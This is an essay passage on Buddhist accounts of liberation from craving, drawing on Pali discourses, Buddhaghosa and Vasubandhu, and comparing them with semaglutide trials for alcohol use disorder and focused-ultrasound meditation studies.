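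Under this reply, more capable people may still liberate themselves, which is a large concession. In *Chapter on Shinjin*, Shinran says that *all* beings lack a true mind, which would rule those people out too. Yuien's best evidence for the stronger view is that even virtuous monks of the Shingon and Tendai schools pray to be enlightened in their next life. That suggests few of them expected to reach enlightenment in this life, but not that nobody could.

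### "Buddhism teaches self-liberation"

The claim that liberation is one's own work roughly fits the main Pali passages on effort, if it leaves room for a teacher. It also fits Theravāda doctrine and much of Zen. Tantric Buddhists would accept it only if it left room for what the teacher transmits. Shin Buddhists reject it and would regard the attempt to liberate oneself as one of the obstacles to liberation.

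The statement sounds more plausible to English-speaking readers today than it would have in medieval Japan, partly because of the kind of Buddhism that reached the West. In an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, the scholar Robert Sharf describes "Buddhist modernism", a movement that began in the late nineteenth century. Asian reformers, many of them Western-educated, were responding to the charge that religion was blind faith run by corrupt priests. Like liberal Protestants, they put personal experience at the centre and treated ritual and institutions as secondary. D. T. Suzuki, the most influential interpreter of Zen for Western readers, borrowed the idea of pure experience, unshaped by culture, from the psychologist William James. Two Burmese teachers, Mahasi Sayadaw and U Ba Khin, developed the techniques that most American students of insight meditation now learn. Their emphasis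 on reaching such experiences quickly was controversial among other Theravādins.

Sharf is writing about inner experience, not sayings on self-reliance, and the reformers didn't invent those sayings. But if liberation is a private experience, "you must do it yourself" can easily be heard as "you need nobody else". Soma's "charter of free inquiry" and the "only" that translators add to Dhammapada 276 encourage the same reading. Sharf thinks the main loss is the sangha, the community of Buddhists, which the tradition counts as one of its three treasures. He doesn't think simplifying Buddhism is only a modern or Western habit, though. Shinran's followers in medieval Japan did it too when they reduced the religion to a single practice.

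## Is the absence of craving the same as freedom from it?

Buddhists disagree about who brings about liberation, but they generally agree that it is a permanent end to craving, not just a temporary absence of it. A man who has just finished a large dinner doesn't crave food, but he isn't liberated. In three discourses of the *Majjhima Nikāya*, the Buddha criticizes people whose ideals overlook this difference. He uses the example of a baby in two of the discourses and a blind man in the third.

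### The baby who does no evil

In discourse 78, a carpenter named Pañcakanga visits Uggāhamāna, a wandering teacher with about three hundred followers. Uggāhamāna tells him that a man is perfect if he does no evil with his body, speaks no evil, has no evil intentions and doesn't earn his living by evil means. The carpenter neither agrees nor disagrees, but goes to ask the Buddha.

The Buddha replies that a baby would then be a perfected ascetic. In Ñanamoli and Bodhi's translation of *MN78*, he says a baby doesn't have the notion "body", so it can do no evil with its body "beyond mere wriggling". Its speech goes no further than whining, its intentions go no further than sulking, and its livelihood is its mother's milk.

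Uggāhamāna claims that anyone with the four qualities is perfect. The Buddha replies that a baby has all four. He leaves unstated that a baby is not perfect, but Uggāhamāna could hardly deny it. So Uggāhamāna's claim is false, and doing no evil is not enough to make someone perfect, though it may still be necessary.

Uggāhamāna could revise his definition to say that a perfect man does no evil even though he is able to. This would exclude the baby, who is too young to do evil. The Buddha doesn't consider this revision. He puts an adult with the four qualities "in the same category" as the baby, which seems harsh on a man who has resisted temptation for years.

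The rest of the discourse explains the harshness. The Buddha says that bad habits come from a mind affected by lust, hate or delusion, and a man with such a mind can behave well for a long time. To be perfect, he must understand what his bad habits are, where they come from, where they end and how to practise to end them. More surprisingly, he must understand the same things about his good habits. The Buddha describes a monk who is virtuous "but he does not identify with his virtue". A note in the translation explains that a liberated person goes on behaving well without thinking of the virtue as "I" or "mine". Shinran had a similar worry about people who rely on their own goodness.

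The Buddha then defines a perfect person as someone who has ten qualities: the eight factors of the path, from right view to right concentration, together with right knowledge and right deliverance, all in the form they take in someone who has finished training. Uggāhamāna's four criteria were all things that a perfect man lacks.

### The baby's underlying tendency

Discourse 64 explains further what the baby's innocence lacks. The Buddha asks his monks whether they remember the five lower fetters, which tie people to rebirth in the world of the senses. A monk named Mālunkyāputta lists them correctly: identity view (the belief that one's body or mind is a self), doubt, adherence to rules and observances, sensual desire, and ill will. The Buddha rebukes him anyway. According to the old commentary, which a note in Dhamma.gift's *MN64* summarizes, Mālunkyāputta thought the fetters bind a person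 only while they are assailing him, and that he is free the rest of the time.

The Buddha says that followers of other teachers could refute this with the example of a baby. A baby has no notion of sensual pleasures, so sensual desire can't arise in it, yet "the underlying tendency to sensual lust lies within him." The Buddha makes the same point about the other four fetters. An underlying tendency (*anusaya*) is a disposition to crave, hate or misperceive that persists when the person feels no craving. Thanissaro calls it a "latent tendency" in *The Longer Exhortation to Māluṅkya*.

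The argument is that the baby feels no sensual desire but isn't free of it, so freedom from desire must be more than not feeling it. This requires the baby to have an underlying tendency to sensual desire, which the Buddha asserts but doesn't prove. The fact that babies grow into adults who crave doesn't prove it either, because they may acquire craving later. Babies in Japan grow into adults who speak Japanese, and nobody thinks they are born with an underlying tendency to Japanese.

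Early Buddhists could reply that craving led to the baby's birth, so the baby brings the tendency with it from an earlier life. Someone who doubts rebirth can still point out that children learn Japanese only from people who speak it, while nobody has to teach them to want sweets. This supports an inborn tendency to sensual desire fairly well. It gives weaker support to an inborn tendency to adhere to rules and observances, which children seem to learn from other people, more as they learn Japanese.

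Mālunkyāputta's mistake is easier to see in an adult. A man with a violent temper still has it when he is asleep. The commentaries distinguish three levels at which a defilement such as anger can exist. While the man sleeps, his anger is only an underlying tendency. If someone insults him and he can think of nothing else, the anger has reached the second level, where it obsesses the mind. If he hits the person, it has reached the third, where it motivates what he does or says. Buddhaghosa's *Visuddhimagga*, a meditation manual from about the fifth century that Theravādins treat as authoritative, gives a remedy for each level. Good conduct prevents the blow, concentration prevents the obsession, and insight removes the tendency.

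It is less clear what the tendency *is* while the man sleeps. In the *Abhidharmakośa*, a survey of Buddhist doctrine from outside the Theravāda, the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu, who lived at about the same time, describes an underlying tendency as the sleeping state of a defilement that is awake when active. In its sleeping state, the defilement is a capacity, left in a person by earlier anger, to produce more anger. He compares it to memory. A woman still remembers her childhood address while she is thinking about something else, in the sense that she is able to recall it. On this account, an underlying tendency is no more mysterious than other capacities people have when they aren't using them.

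The Theravāda commentary treats the fetter and the underlying tendency as one defilement, called a fetter because it binds people and a tendency because they haven't abandoned it. The Buddha says a well-taught disciple abandons each fetter "together with the underlying tendency to it". That phrase would add nothing if people were free whenever a fetter was inactive.

He also says that nobody can abandon the fetters without the path, just as nobody can cut out a tree's heartwood without first cutting through the bark and sapwood. On this path, a monk enters a deep state of meditation and examines the feelings, perceptions and other events that make it up. He sees them as impermanent, as suffering, "as a disease, as a tumour, as a barb", and as not self, and turns his mind towards nibbāna. The heartwood simile illustrates the claim that there is no other way, but it isn't evidence for that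 claim, and it leaves open whether each person must do this work themselves.

The monk may come very close to liberation and still fall short because he delights in the practice itself. The commentary explains that he is still attached to calm and insight. He has cut all five lower fetters, so he has no sensual desire or even a tendency to it, and he is reborn in a high heaven and liberated there. He has very little craving by any ordinary standard, but the Buddha does not count him as liberated in this life.

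### The blind man's senses

In discourse 152, the Buddha asks a student named Uttara how his teacher, the brahmin Pārāsariya, trains disciples to develop their faculties, meaning the senses and the mind. Uttara says they learn not to see sights or hear sounds. Thanissaro, in *The Development of the Faculties*, adds in brackets that they do this in a trance. The Buddha replies that, in that case, blind and deaf people have developed faculties, and Uttara has no answer. Tan, in *Indriya Bhavana Sutta*, reports that a Chinese version has the same exchange, so the exchange is probably older than either text.

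The argument works like the first one, about the baby. If not seeing were enough for developed faculties, a blind man would have them just by being blind, and he doesn't. Uttara could have answered that Pārāsariya's disciples stop seeing at will, which a blind man can't do. That would be a real skill, but when they came out of the trance, they would see the same tempting things as before and want them just as much.

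The Buddha then tells Ānanda what developed faculties are. In Ñanamoli and Bodhi's translation of *MN152*, a monk sees something, and an agreeable feeling, a disagreeable one or a mix of both arises in him. He understands that this is "conditioned, gross, dependently arisen" and that equanimity is more peaceful. The liking or dislike stops and equanimity replaces it, as quickly as a man can open or shut his eyes. His response to a thought vanishes like a few drops of water on an iron plate that has been heating all day. The monk can't practise this by avoiding sights and sounds, since he needs something to respond to.

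A disciple who is still in training has likings and dislikes and is "repelled, humiliated, and disgusted" by them. A liberated person has neither the likings nor the disgust. The translators explain in a note that for this person the agreeable and the disagreeable are only feelings, because the underlying tendencies have gone. He can also choose to see something repulsive without repulsion, for example by directing loving-kindness at a person he would otherwise find repellent. Or he can see something attractive as repulsive, or stay equanimous.

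So a liberated person still feels pleasure and pain, and can respond to them in more ways than other people can. Someone too depressed to want anything would not qualify, because their wanting has stopped, like the blind man's sight, without any gain in skill or understanding.

### Cutting off the wrong thing

In Horner's translation, *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka*, the monastic code describes a monk who is "tormented by dissatisfaction" and cuts off his own penis. The Buddha calls him foolish, says that he "cut off one thing when another should have been cut off", and makes it a grave offence for any monk to do the same. An older translation, *On the Daily Life of the Bhikkhus*, explains the monk's trouble as a distaste for meditation and similar practices, but his choice of remedy makes sexual desire the more likely explanation.

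The Buddha doesn't say what the monk should have cut off. According to the sub-commentary, it was the obsession with passion. Thanissaro reports this in *The Buddhist Monastic Code II*, in a passage that Macpherson, Seven and colleagues (2014) reprint.

The Buddha gives a verdict here but no argument, so a reader has to supply the premises. The monk was tormented by his desire, and the organ is not the desire, so he removed the wrong thing. The operation may still have weakened the desire, since castration often lowers sexual desire, as some modern drugs do, and the text doesn't record how the monk felt afterwards. At most, one can conclude that a weaker desire would still not have been what he became a monk to achieve.

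The penalty by itself is poor evidence about liberation, because the same chapter forbids monks to comb their hair or rub themselves against trees when they bathe. The Buddha made those rules after laypeople complained that the monks looked like pleasure-seekers or wrestlers. But the castrated monk's offence is more serious, no layperson complains about him, and the Buddha's remark is about the monk's mistake rather than his reputation.

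The monk made a drastic effort himself, whereas a baby makes no effort to be innocent and a blind man usually makes none to be blind. If the effort claim means only that people must act for themselves, the monk satisfied it. But the claim is about the practice that leads to liberation, and that practice does not include cutting off part of the body.

The Sutra of Forty-two Sections, a short collection of sayings in Chinese, contains a similar story. Scholars dispute its date of composition, but Hou (2019) writes in *Where is God?* that it has circulated in China since the fifth century, in several editions. A man who can't stop lusting wants to castrate himself, and the Buddha tells him he would do better to cut off his mind. The mind is like an overseer, and when the overseer stops, his workers stop too.

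The Buddha thus gives the reason missing from the monastic code, that the body acts on the mind's orders. This is only partly true, because the body also affects the mind, as when hunger makes it hard to think about anything except food. Taken literally, "Cut off your mind" is also an odd instruction, since a person with no thoughts would be in much the same condition as Pārāsariya's disciples in their trance. Near the beginning of City of Ten Thousand Buddhas' *Sutra in Forty-Two Sections*, the Buddha describes monks who "cut off desire, renounce love, and recognize the source of their minds". He therefore more likely means that they should cut off desire, which includes recognizing where it comes from.

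### A pot, a lamp and a thunderbolt

Buddhists needed a way to describe people who have done more than the baby to abandon craving but are not yet free of it. Buddhaghosa distinguishes three ways of abandoning a defilement, which Nyanamoli (also spelled Ñanamoli) translates as abandoning by suppressing, by substitution of opposites and by cutting off.

Concentration suppresses sensual desire and ill will because a meditator absorbed in a single object has no room for them. Buddhaghosa compares this to pushing down water weeds with a porous pot. The weeds are still alive and will float back up when someone takes the pot away.

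In substitution of opposites, a person uses a particular insight to displace a particular mistake, as a lamp drives out darkness. While contemplating impermanence, for example, people don't take things to be permanent. Buddhaghosa describes eighteen such contemplations. At the last, in the translation at theravada.su, the mind recoils from everything conditioned, like a water drop on a sloping lotus leaf. Unlike suppression, this is a kind of understanding, but the mistake can return when the insight lapses.

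Cutting off is permanent. The insight that comes with each stage of awakening destroys certain fetters, which Buddhaghosa compares to a tree struck by a thunderbolt. In another of his similes, a man who is sick of a tree's flowers and fruit drives poisonous thorns into its four sides so that it can no longer reproduce. If he only picked the flowers and fruit, the tree would grow more. The thorns represent the four stages of awakening, and a person who reaches the last stage is fully liberated.

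Only cutting off is liberation, but the other two help a person reach it. In discourse 64, the monk first calms his mind and then examines the calm, so suppression gives him the conditions for insight.

Suppression can also fool the person who achieves it. The *Visuddhimagga* tells of an elder, Mahānāga, who had meditated so well for sixty years that he believed he was liberated. His former student Dhammadinna, who was liberated, saw that his teacher was not. Dhammadinna asked the elder to create an elephant by psychic power and make it charge at himself, trumpeting. The elder did so, but the elephant frightened him and he jumped up to run. Dhammadinna caught him by the hem of his robe and asked whether a liberated person could be timid. The elder realized his mistake and asked for help. Dhammadinna gave him a subject to meditate on, and he was liberated almost at once.

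The elder was sincere but wrong about his own mind for sixty years, because nothing had disturbed it. His case is a problem for anyone who judges liberation by how little craving they feel. It also complicates the idea that people can know the truth for themselves without relying on others. The elder needed Dhammadinna to tell him that he didn't yet know it, although Dhammadinna could not do the final meditation for him.

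### Two ways for craving to stop

Another question is why a craving has failed to arise, and Vasubandhu's distinction between two kinds of cessation helps answer it. Kramer, in a comparison of several Buddhist treatises, calls them cessation obtained through consideration (*pratisaṃkhyānirodha*) and cessation not obtained through consideration (*apratisaṃkhyānirodha*). "Consideration" here means discernment of the four noble truths. In the opening verses of the *Abhidharmakośa*, Vasubandhu writes that the defilements cannot be extinguished without discernment.

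In the first kind of cessation, a person's discernment separates them from a defilement. Buddhists who accept this scheme identify this kind with nibbāna. In the second kind, something fails to arise because one of its conditions is missing. Vasubandhu's example is someone whose eye and mind are on one patch of colour while other colours, sounds and smells come and go. Hearing requires a sound that is present, so nobody can now hear the sounds that have passed.

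Both kinds are permanent, even the second, since nobody will ever hear the sound that the person missed. The person can still hear other sounds, though, because the missing condition prevented one event without changing the capacity to hear. Vasubandhu also mentions a person who dies early, whose remaining years will never occur. If this person was a drinker, he will never again want alcohol in this life, but Buddhists wouldn't say that he has been liberated from wanting it, because they would expect him to take the tendency into his next life.

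The permanent absence of a craving is therefore not enough for liberation either. It matters whether the craving is absent because discernment removed the person's disposition to it, or because something else it needed was missing. Buddhist philosophers classed both kinds of cessation as "unconditioned", meaning that no cause produces them, and Kramer finds that their lists of unconditioned things vary from three items to nine. They disagreed about whether a cessation is a real thing or just an absence, but one can distinguish the two kinds without settling that dispute.

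### A man who stops wanting a drink

Suppose a man who drinks every evening takes a job on a ship with no alcohol aboard. He thinks about drinking constantly for a week, but after a month he has stopped, because there is no bar to walk past and no smell of beer. He feels no craving, but he hasn't abandoned it in any of Buddhaghosa's three senses, which are suppressing it by concentration, countering it with an insight and cutting it off. In Vasubandhu's terms, the cravings he would have felt on those evenings will never occur, because their conditions were missing. His underlying tendency is intact, and he may well get drunk on his first night ashore. He is in a similar position to the baby, except that he has a history of drinking and could have told us in advance what would happen.

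Now suppose he stays at home and learns to meditate. While he is absorbed in his breathing, he has no wish for a drink, even with a bottle in the next room. He has quieted the craving by his own effort, which is called abandoning by suppression. The effect may outlast the meditation by hours or, if he becomes as skilled as Mahānāga, by decades. It is useful, because a sober and calm man can examine his craving more easily than one overcome by it. But the craving is still alive, like weeds held down by a pot, and it can return.

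In a third case he understands the wanting. When it arises, he looks at it and sees what it consists of, perhaps a tightness in the chest, a mental picture of a drink, and a feeling that everything will be all right once he has drunk it. He sees these change and fade, and sees that none of them is a self that has to have a drink. This is different from knowing that alcohol is bad for him, which he may have known for years while still wanting a drink. While he looks at the wanting in this way, it no longer compels him. So far this is only substitution of opposites, and tomorrow he may be tired and forget to look.

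If his understanding becomes complete, the craving doesn't arise even when he is tired, unhappy and holding a full glass. Buddhaghosa would call this cutting off, and Vasubandhu would call it cessation through discernment. But the fetter is sensual desire in general, which includes more than the desire for alcohol. In Theravāda doctrine, a person who cuts off sensual desire loses it for everything, so a man who stops craving alcohol through understanding but takes up gambling hasn't cut off sensual desire.

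The categories are a poor fit for the many people who lose their taste for alcohol for good without meditating or hearing of non-self. They haven't suppressed the craving by concentration, and they haven't cut off the fetter, since they still want other things. Buddhaghosa would presumably answer that the tendency to sensual desire is still there and has moved to other objects. This is reasonable, but it means that losing a single craving, even permanently, is never enough to show progress towards liberation.

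For some months an observer might not be able to tell these men apart, because none of them is drinking and all of them truthfully say they don't want to. Offering them a drink would probably expose the sailor, but it might not expose the meditator. His teacher would have to find a test like Mahānāga's elephant.

### What liberation requires beyond low craving

The baby and the blind man show that liberation requires more than the absence of bad conduct, felt desire or sense experience. They don't show that insight is the only thing that could supply what is missing. That further claim depends on what the Buddha says about the path in discourse 64, and on Vasubandhu's statement that nothing but discernment ends the defilements. Taking the texts together, a liberated person must meet these requirements, whether or not an outside cause could help to meet them:

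- The underlying tendency has gone, so craving doesn't return when the circumstances that used to provoke it do.
- This is true of every kind of craving, including attachment to calm and to the practice itself, and hatred and delusion have ended as well.
- Insight brought this about. The person has seen directly that the things they craved are impermanent and unsatisfactory and that none of them is a self.
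- The person still sees, hears and feels, and can meet what is pleasant or painful with equanimity.
- The person has the ten qualities that the Buddha described to the carpenter, and behaves well without treating virtue as "mine".

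## What happens to people whose craving is lowered by a drug or a device?

The man who drinks every evening could also try a weekly injection of semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. The drug imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the small intestine releases. Brain areas involved in reward and addiction also make GLP-1, and some people who took semaglutide to lose weight found they wanted less alcohol too. Researchers have now tested this effect in randomized trials. Another group has been aiming ultrasound at the brains of meditators, hoping to help them let go of craving.

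The drug trials measured craving but not what people understood about it. In the ultrasound studies, participants reported on something closer to understanding, such as how far they could stand back from their thoughts, but the main results concern attention, mood and brain activity, not craving.

### Two trials of semaglutide

*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 48 adults in North Carolina. For nine weeks, half received weekly low-dose injections of semaglutide and half received a placebo. All met the criteria for alcohol use disorder, which involves losing control over one's drinking, but none was trying to cut down. The trial is therefore a good test of what the drug can do without any effort from the person taking it.

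Before the treatment and again after eight weeks, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying the first sip for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Those on semaglutide drank less than those on placebo. The standardized effect was −0.48 (the researchers count 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large), but it is based on only 25 people, partly because some chose not to drink at all. Semaglutide didn't make people more likely to abstain, nor did it make them wait longer. The researchers suggest that it may have made people feel sooner that they had had enough, which fits these results better than the idea that it helped them resist.

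*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Copenhagen with 108 participants, all with obesity and all wanting help with their drinking. A nurse also offered everyone up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy on motivation, craving and how to avoid relapse. During the injections, participants wore blindfolds and listened to music through headphones so they wouldn't hear the click of the semaglutide pen.

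| | North Carolina | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Weekly dose | 0.5 mg by week 8 | up to 2.4 mg |
| Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30 | fell more on semaglutide (standardized effect −0.39) | fell 9.2 points on semaglutide, 6.1 on placebo |
| Heavy drinking days | fell more over time on semaglutide | fell 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide, 26.4 on placebo |
| Days without alcohol | no difference | no clear difference (p = 0.051) |

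The Copenhagen participants started with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, those on semaglutide had about 5 and those on placebo about 9. The US National Institutes of Health press release *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* gives the fall on semaglutide as 41.1%, which would have left them with about 10. The paper gives this figure in percentage points, so the improvement was larger than the release suggests.

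Semaglutide had a more modest effect on craving, lowering it by an estimated 3 or so points out of 30 compared with placebo (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.1). A person could notice a change of that size and still want a drink. The placebo group's craving fell by two thirds as much as the semaglutide group's, perhaps because of the therapy, the weekly attention, or their own expectations. People also tend to seek treatment when their drinking is at its worst, so some would have improved anyway.

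The participants rated their own craving, which no blood test can check, and there is some reason to doubt their ratings. The placebo group reported drinking nearly half as much alcohol as before, yet their average blood level of phosphatidyl ethanol, a marker of recent drinking, didn't change. In the semaglutide group, that level fell. The blood tests support the claim that the drug reduced drinking, but they also suggest that some people on placebo drank more than they admitted.

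Many participants could probably guess which treatment they were getting, because 57% of those on semaglutide had nausea, against 7% of those on placebo. Five people left the placebo group after obtaining semaglutide elsewhere. Klausen and colleagues argue that nausea doesn't explain the result, since it was mostly temporary and the reduction in drinking lasted throughout the trial. This is a good argument against the suggestion that people drank less because they felt sick, but a weaker one against the suggestion that they reported wanting less alcohol because they expected to want less.

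The Novo Nordisk Foundation helped fund the Copenhagen trial, and three of its authors declared ties to Novo Nordisk. The paper states that neither the funders nor the manufacturer had any part in designing the trial or analysing its data.

Not every trial of this kind of drug has succeeded. The review *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* describes an earlier trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, in 127 people with alcohol use disorder, of whom only 58 finished. Exenatide didn't reduce heavy drinking in the group as a whole, even though brain scans of some participants showed a weaker response to alcohol cues in areas linked to reward. It did seem to help people with obesity.

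Craving wasn't the main outcome in either semaglutide trial. Another review, *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, lists a completed trial of semaglutide tablets in 135 adults where craving was one of the main outcomes.

### When the injections stop

Researchers would have to follow people after they stop taking semaglutide to know whether it removes a craving or only suppresses it. The Copenhagen team phoned participants five weeks after the trial, but only to ask about their safety. The paper lists the lack of drinking data after week 26 as a key limitation. In North Carolina, the last visit was about a week after the last injection. The level of semaglutide in the body takes about a week to fall by half, so much of the drug was still present.

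*Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* (Wang, Volkow and colleagues, 2024) used health records to follow 83,825 patients with obesity for longer. Over twelve months, patients on semaglutide were 50% to 56% less likely to develop alcohol use disorder, or to have it return, than patients on other weight-loss drugs. But the records contain diagnoses, not measures of craving, and the patients weren't assigned to their drugs at random.

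People who stop taking semaglutide usually regain much of the weight they lost, which suggests that their appetite for food returns. Their desire to drink alcohol may return too, but these trials can't show whether it does.

The two trials do show less craving during treatment. In one respect, people on semaglutide are better off than the sailor on his dry ship, since those in the laboratory had their favourite drink in front of them and still drank less. But they haven't learned a skill, as a meditator does who quiets a craving by concentrating. In Buddhaghosa's simile, the drug would be the pot that holds down the water weeds, and neither trial tested whether the underlying tendency to crave remains.

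Neither trial included a question about whether participants saw their craving differently, for example as a feeling that comes and goes. The therapy in Copenhagen may have taught some participants to see it that way, but both groups attended about seven sessions on average, so therapy alone is unlikely to explain the larger fall in the semaglutide group.

It is also unclear how many kinds of craving the drug affects. Among the 13 smokers in North Carolina, those on semaglutide cut down more than those on placebo, but the 31 smokers in Copenhagen showed no such difference. Both groups are too small to show whether semaglutide weakens craving in general.

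### Relief and emptiness

Accounts from people who take these drugs to lose weight are more detailed than the trial results, though most of those below are second-hand. In one, which The American Conservative repeats from The Atlantic, a woman found that her thoughts about food "quieted down". Other users have reported less nail-biting, skin-picking and shopping.

*Spiritual Speed* (2025), a blog post, summarizes an Atlantic article whose author asked about this at a Buddhist monastery. Some users said they felt liberated, while others found life less joyful or even empty. According to the post, Sister True Vow, a nun at the monastery, said that Buddhists have long regarded desire as a central cause of suffering, and that letting go of cravings over years of reflection is psychologically different from a medical shortcut. *Spiritual Speed* adds that the sudden change can be jarring but might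 prompt people to examine what makes them happy.

The nun's distinction is plausible. Someone who has spent years watching a craving weaken has probably learned what sets it off and what it feels like when it passes, whereas someone who loses it within weeks of an injection may have learned neither. But the trials above didn't compare the drug with years of reflection, so they don't show how large this difference is or whether reflecting afterwards could make up for it.

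The post also mentions that neuroscience distinguishes *wanting* something from *liking* it, which may help explain why users' accounts differ. Suppose one person on semaglutide stops thinking about cake but still enjoys it when a friend serves it, while another no longer enjoys cake, or much else. They could have the same score on a craving questionnaire, but the first is closer to the liberated monk in discourse 152, and the second to someone too depressed to want anything.

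The trials give only limited information about emptiness. In Copenhagen, psychological health improved slightly more on semaglutide than on placebo, but overall quality of life did not. In North Carolina, the drug had no significant effect on depression scores. Emptiness may be uncommon, or the questionnaires may have missed it, since a person can lose interest in things without feeling sad. The blog post calls this loss of interest "avolition" and reports that the drugs don't seem to cause more depression or suicidal thoughts than older medications.

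*The Psychology of Ozempic*, a column prompted by a New Yorker article on the weakening of desire in general, suggests that these drugs may reflect a Victorian morality in which desire is a problem. Buddhists also want craving to end, but they don't regard every desire as an obstacle, as Ānanda's reply to Uṇṇābha shows. A drug that weakened every desire might therefore weaken the wish to practise. Neither trial examined whether meditators who take semaglutide go on meditating.

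Buddhists have discussed the drugs in *Weight-loss drugs & the cessation of craving*, a thread on the SuttaCentral forum. The person who started it observes that users lose their craving for food without anyone encouraging them to reflect on the craving. Another replies that people who take the drugs for cosmetic reasons are "just fueling craving". That may be true of someone who has replaced a desire for cake with a desire to be thin, but not of another contributor's husband, who takes the drug on his doctor's advice because his weight is damaging his liver. In a further reply, a contributor asks why people single out these users when people fuel their craving in so many other ways.

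### Ultrasound and the sense of self

The posterior cingulate cortex lies deep in the brain, towards the back. It belongs to the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people daydream, make plans or think about themselves. Earlier studies found that experienced meditators have weaker connections within this network while they meditate. Focused ultrasound can temporarily alter activity in deep regions like this one by sending a narrow beam of sound through the skull.

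*Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network* (Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study of 30 healthy people with an average age of just under 20. Fifteen had five minutes of ultrasound, in 30-second bursts with 30-second rests. The other fifteen had a sham treatment, in which the researchers held an unplugged device against the head. The participants didn't know which treatment they were getting, but the researchers did. Everyone had one brain scan beforehand and two within about half an hour afterwards.

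In the ultrasound group, connections along the midline of the default mode network became weaker. The sham group showed no such change, but when the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference. Only that direct comparison could show that the ultrasound made the difference, because one group can pass the threshold for statistical significance while another just misses it, even if both have changed by similar amounts.

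The mindfulness results have the same problem. Scores on a mindfulness questionnaire rose by about 9 points in the ultrasound group and about 5 in the sham group, whose device was unplugged. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The researchers suggest that people may have become more mindful from lying in a scanner, believing their brains were being stimulated, and answering questions about mindfulness.

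The ultrasound group did differ from the sham group on three of the 21 statements in another questionnaire: "I lost all sense of ego", "My sense of time was distorted" and "I saw events from my past". With 21 statements, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. Eleven of the fifteen people in the ultrasound group also guessed that they had received stimulation, compared with three in the sham group. The researchers take this as a sign that the ultrasound felt different. They may be right, but people who believed they were getting real ultrasound might also have been more willing to report unusual experiences.

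Lord and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference partly to the small sample and the low power of the ultrasound. Both explanations are reasonable, but they mean the study can't distinguish a weak effect from no effect. Participants said they were back to normal about an hour after the ultrasound. Even if the ultrasound worked, the study is evidence of only a temporary change, and it didn't measure craving.

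Joseph "Jay" Sanguinetti, one of the study's authors, received a salary from Sanmai Technologies and held shares in it, and another author was on its payroll. X, formerly Google X, paid two more authors. The study was funded by X and a crowdfunding campaign.

### Experienced meditators and beginners

Ehmann, Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Meditative Development with Transcranial Focused Ultrasound*, gave ultrasound to 28 experienced meditators during a ten-day silent retreat. By the end, the meditators scored significantly higher on questionnaires about mindfulness, awareness of the body, and "nondual awareness", in which the division between oneself and what one perceives seems to fade. But ten days of silent meditation might raise these scores without ultrasound, and the abstract doesn't mention a sham-treatment group.

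The meditators' daily reports are more informative because they let us compare days with and without ultrasound. On stimulation days, participants described more equanimity, better concentration, changes in how they perceived themselves, and sometimes catharsis. If they knew which days were which, they may have noticed these effects because they were looking for them. Experienced meditators are probably better than novices at noticing small changes in their minds, but expectation can still influence them, and even the elder Mahānāga misjudged his own mind.

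*Facilitating Mindfulness Training with Ultrasonic Neuromodulation* (Lord, Lord and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study because it combined ultrasound with practice. In this randomized trial, 24 people who had never meditated followed a two-week mindfulness course. In those who had active ultrasound, the default mode network became more separate from the central executive network, which people use for deliberate, goal-directed thinking. The researchers describe this as a pattern typical of long-term meditators. The abstract, like the retreat study's, gives no effect sizes, and it doesn't describe what the control group received.

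A beginner whose brain activity resembles that of a long-term meditator hasn't necessarily learned what the meditator has, just as a fright can raise a person's heart rate without giving them any exercise. The trial's other findings are more promising. The brain change predicted that people would report more acceptance and choose to meditate for longer. If the ultrasound caused the extra meditation, it led people to make more effort of their own. But this prediction doesn't show that the ultrasound was the cause, because people who took to meditation more readily might have shown a larger brain change as a result.

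Both later studies are preprints, and their abstracts include no results on craving or on whether any benefit lasted for months after the ultrasound stopped. Sanguinetti co-wrote both.

### What Shinzen Young wants the device to do

The American meditation teacher Shinzen Young co-authored all three studies. He was ordained in a Japanese Shingon monastery in 1970 and now teaches a mixture of Theravāda and Mahāyāna techniques. In a Tricycle article, Sanguinetti recalls that he first suggested the project to Young after a retreat in 2014, and that Young told him the technology wasn't ready. They began working together in 2017 and had raised $480,000 by the time of the article, mostly from grants and private foundations.

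Young calls their work "democratizing enlightenment", but says that they are "not replacing enlightenment", or the work of getting over the self or improving one's character. The ultrasound is meant to help people get past obstacles to meditation so that they learn faster. He treats equanimity as central and identifies it with what the Buddha called letting go of craving and aversion.

He suggests that it might work because "the 'okayness' is already there" and people only have to stop interfering with it. This is close to the Dzogchen view of the mind. It fits less well with the doctrine of underlying tendencies, according to which someone who stops grasping for an hour still has the disposition to grasp. But calm can prepare a person for insight, as it does for the monk in discourse 64, so the device could still help someone who then examined their mind.

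Sanguinetti tried the ultrasound on himself for four weeks during an online retreat. He says that within five minutes his mind became much stiller than it did in 45 minutes of ordinary sitting, and that he felt he had a "superpower" for reaching equanimity, even while walking or giving talks. But he was also meditating regularly, knew he was getting the ultrasound, and wanted it to work. Other experienced meditators reported strong effects too, and some compared a session to a week on retreat, but Sanguinetti warns that the placebo effect is hard to separate from their reports. A Theravāda teacher might also worry that Sanguinetti's excitement was a form of attachment to the practice.

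Young is less cautious about this. He says participants report equanimity "without prompting", because they don't know the research has anything to do with meditation. That can't be true of people who had ultrasound on a meditation retreat or during a mindfulness course. The researchers in the 2024 pilot thought participants might have been influenced by the questions in a mindfulness questionnaire they filled in before the ultrasound.

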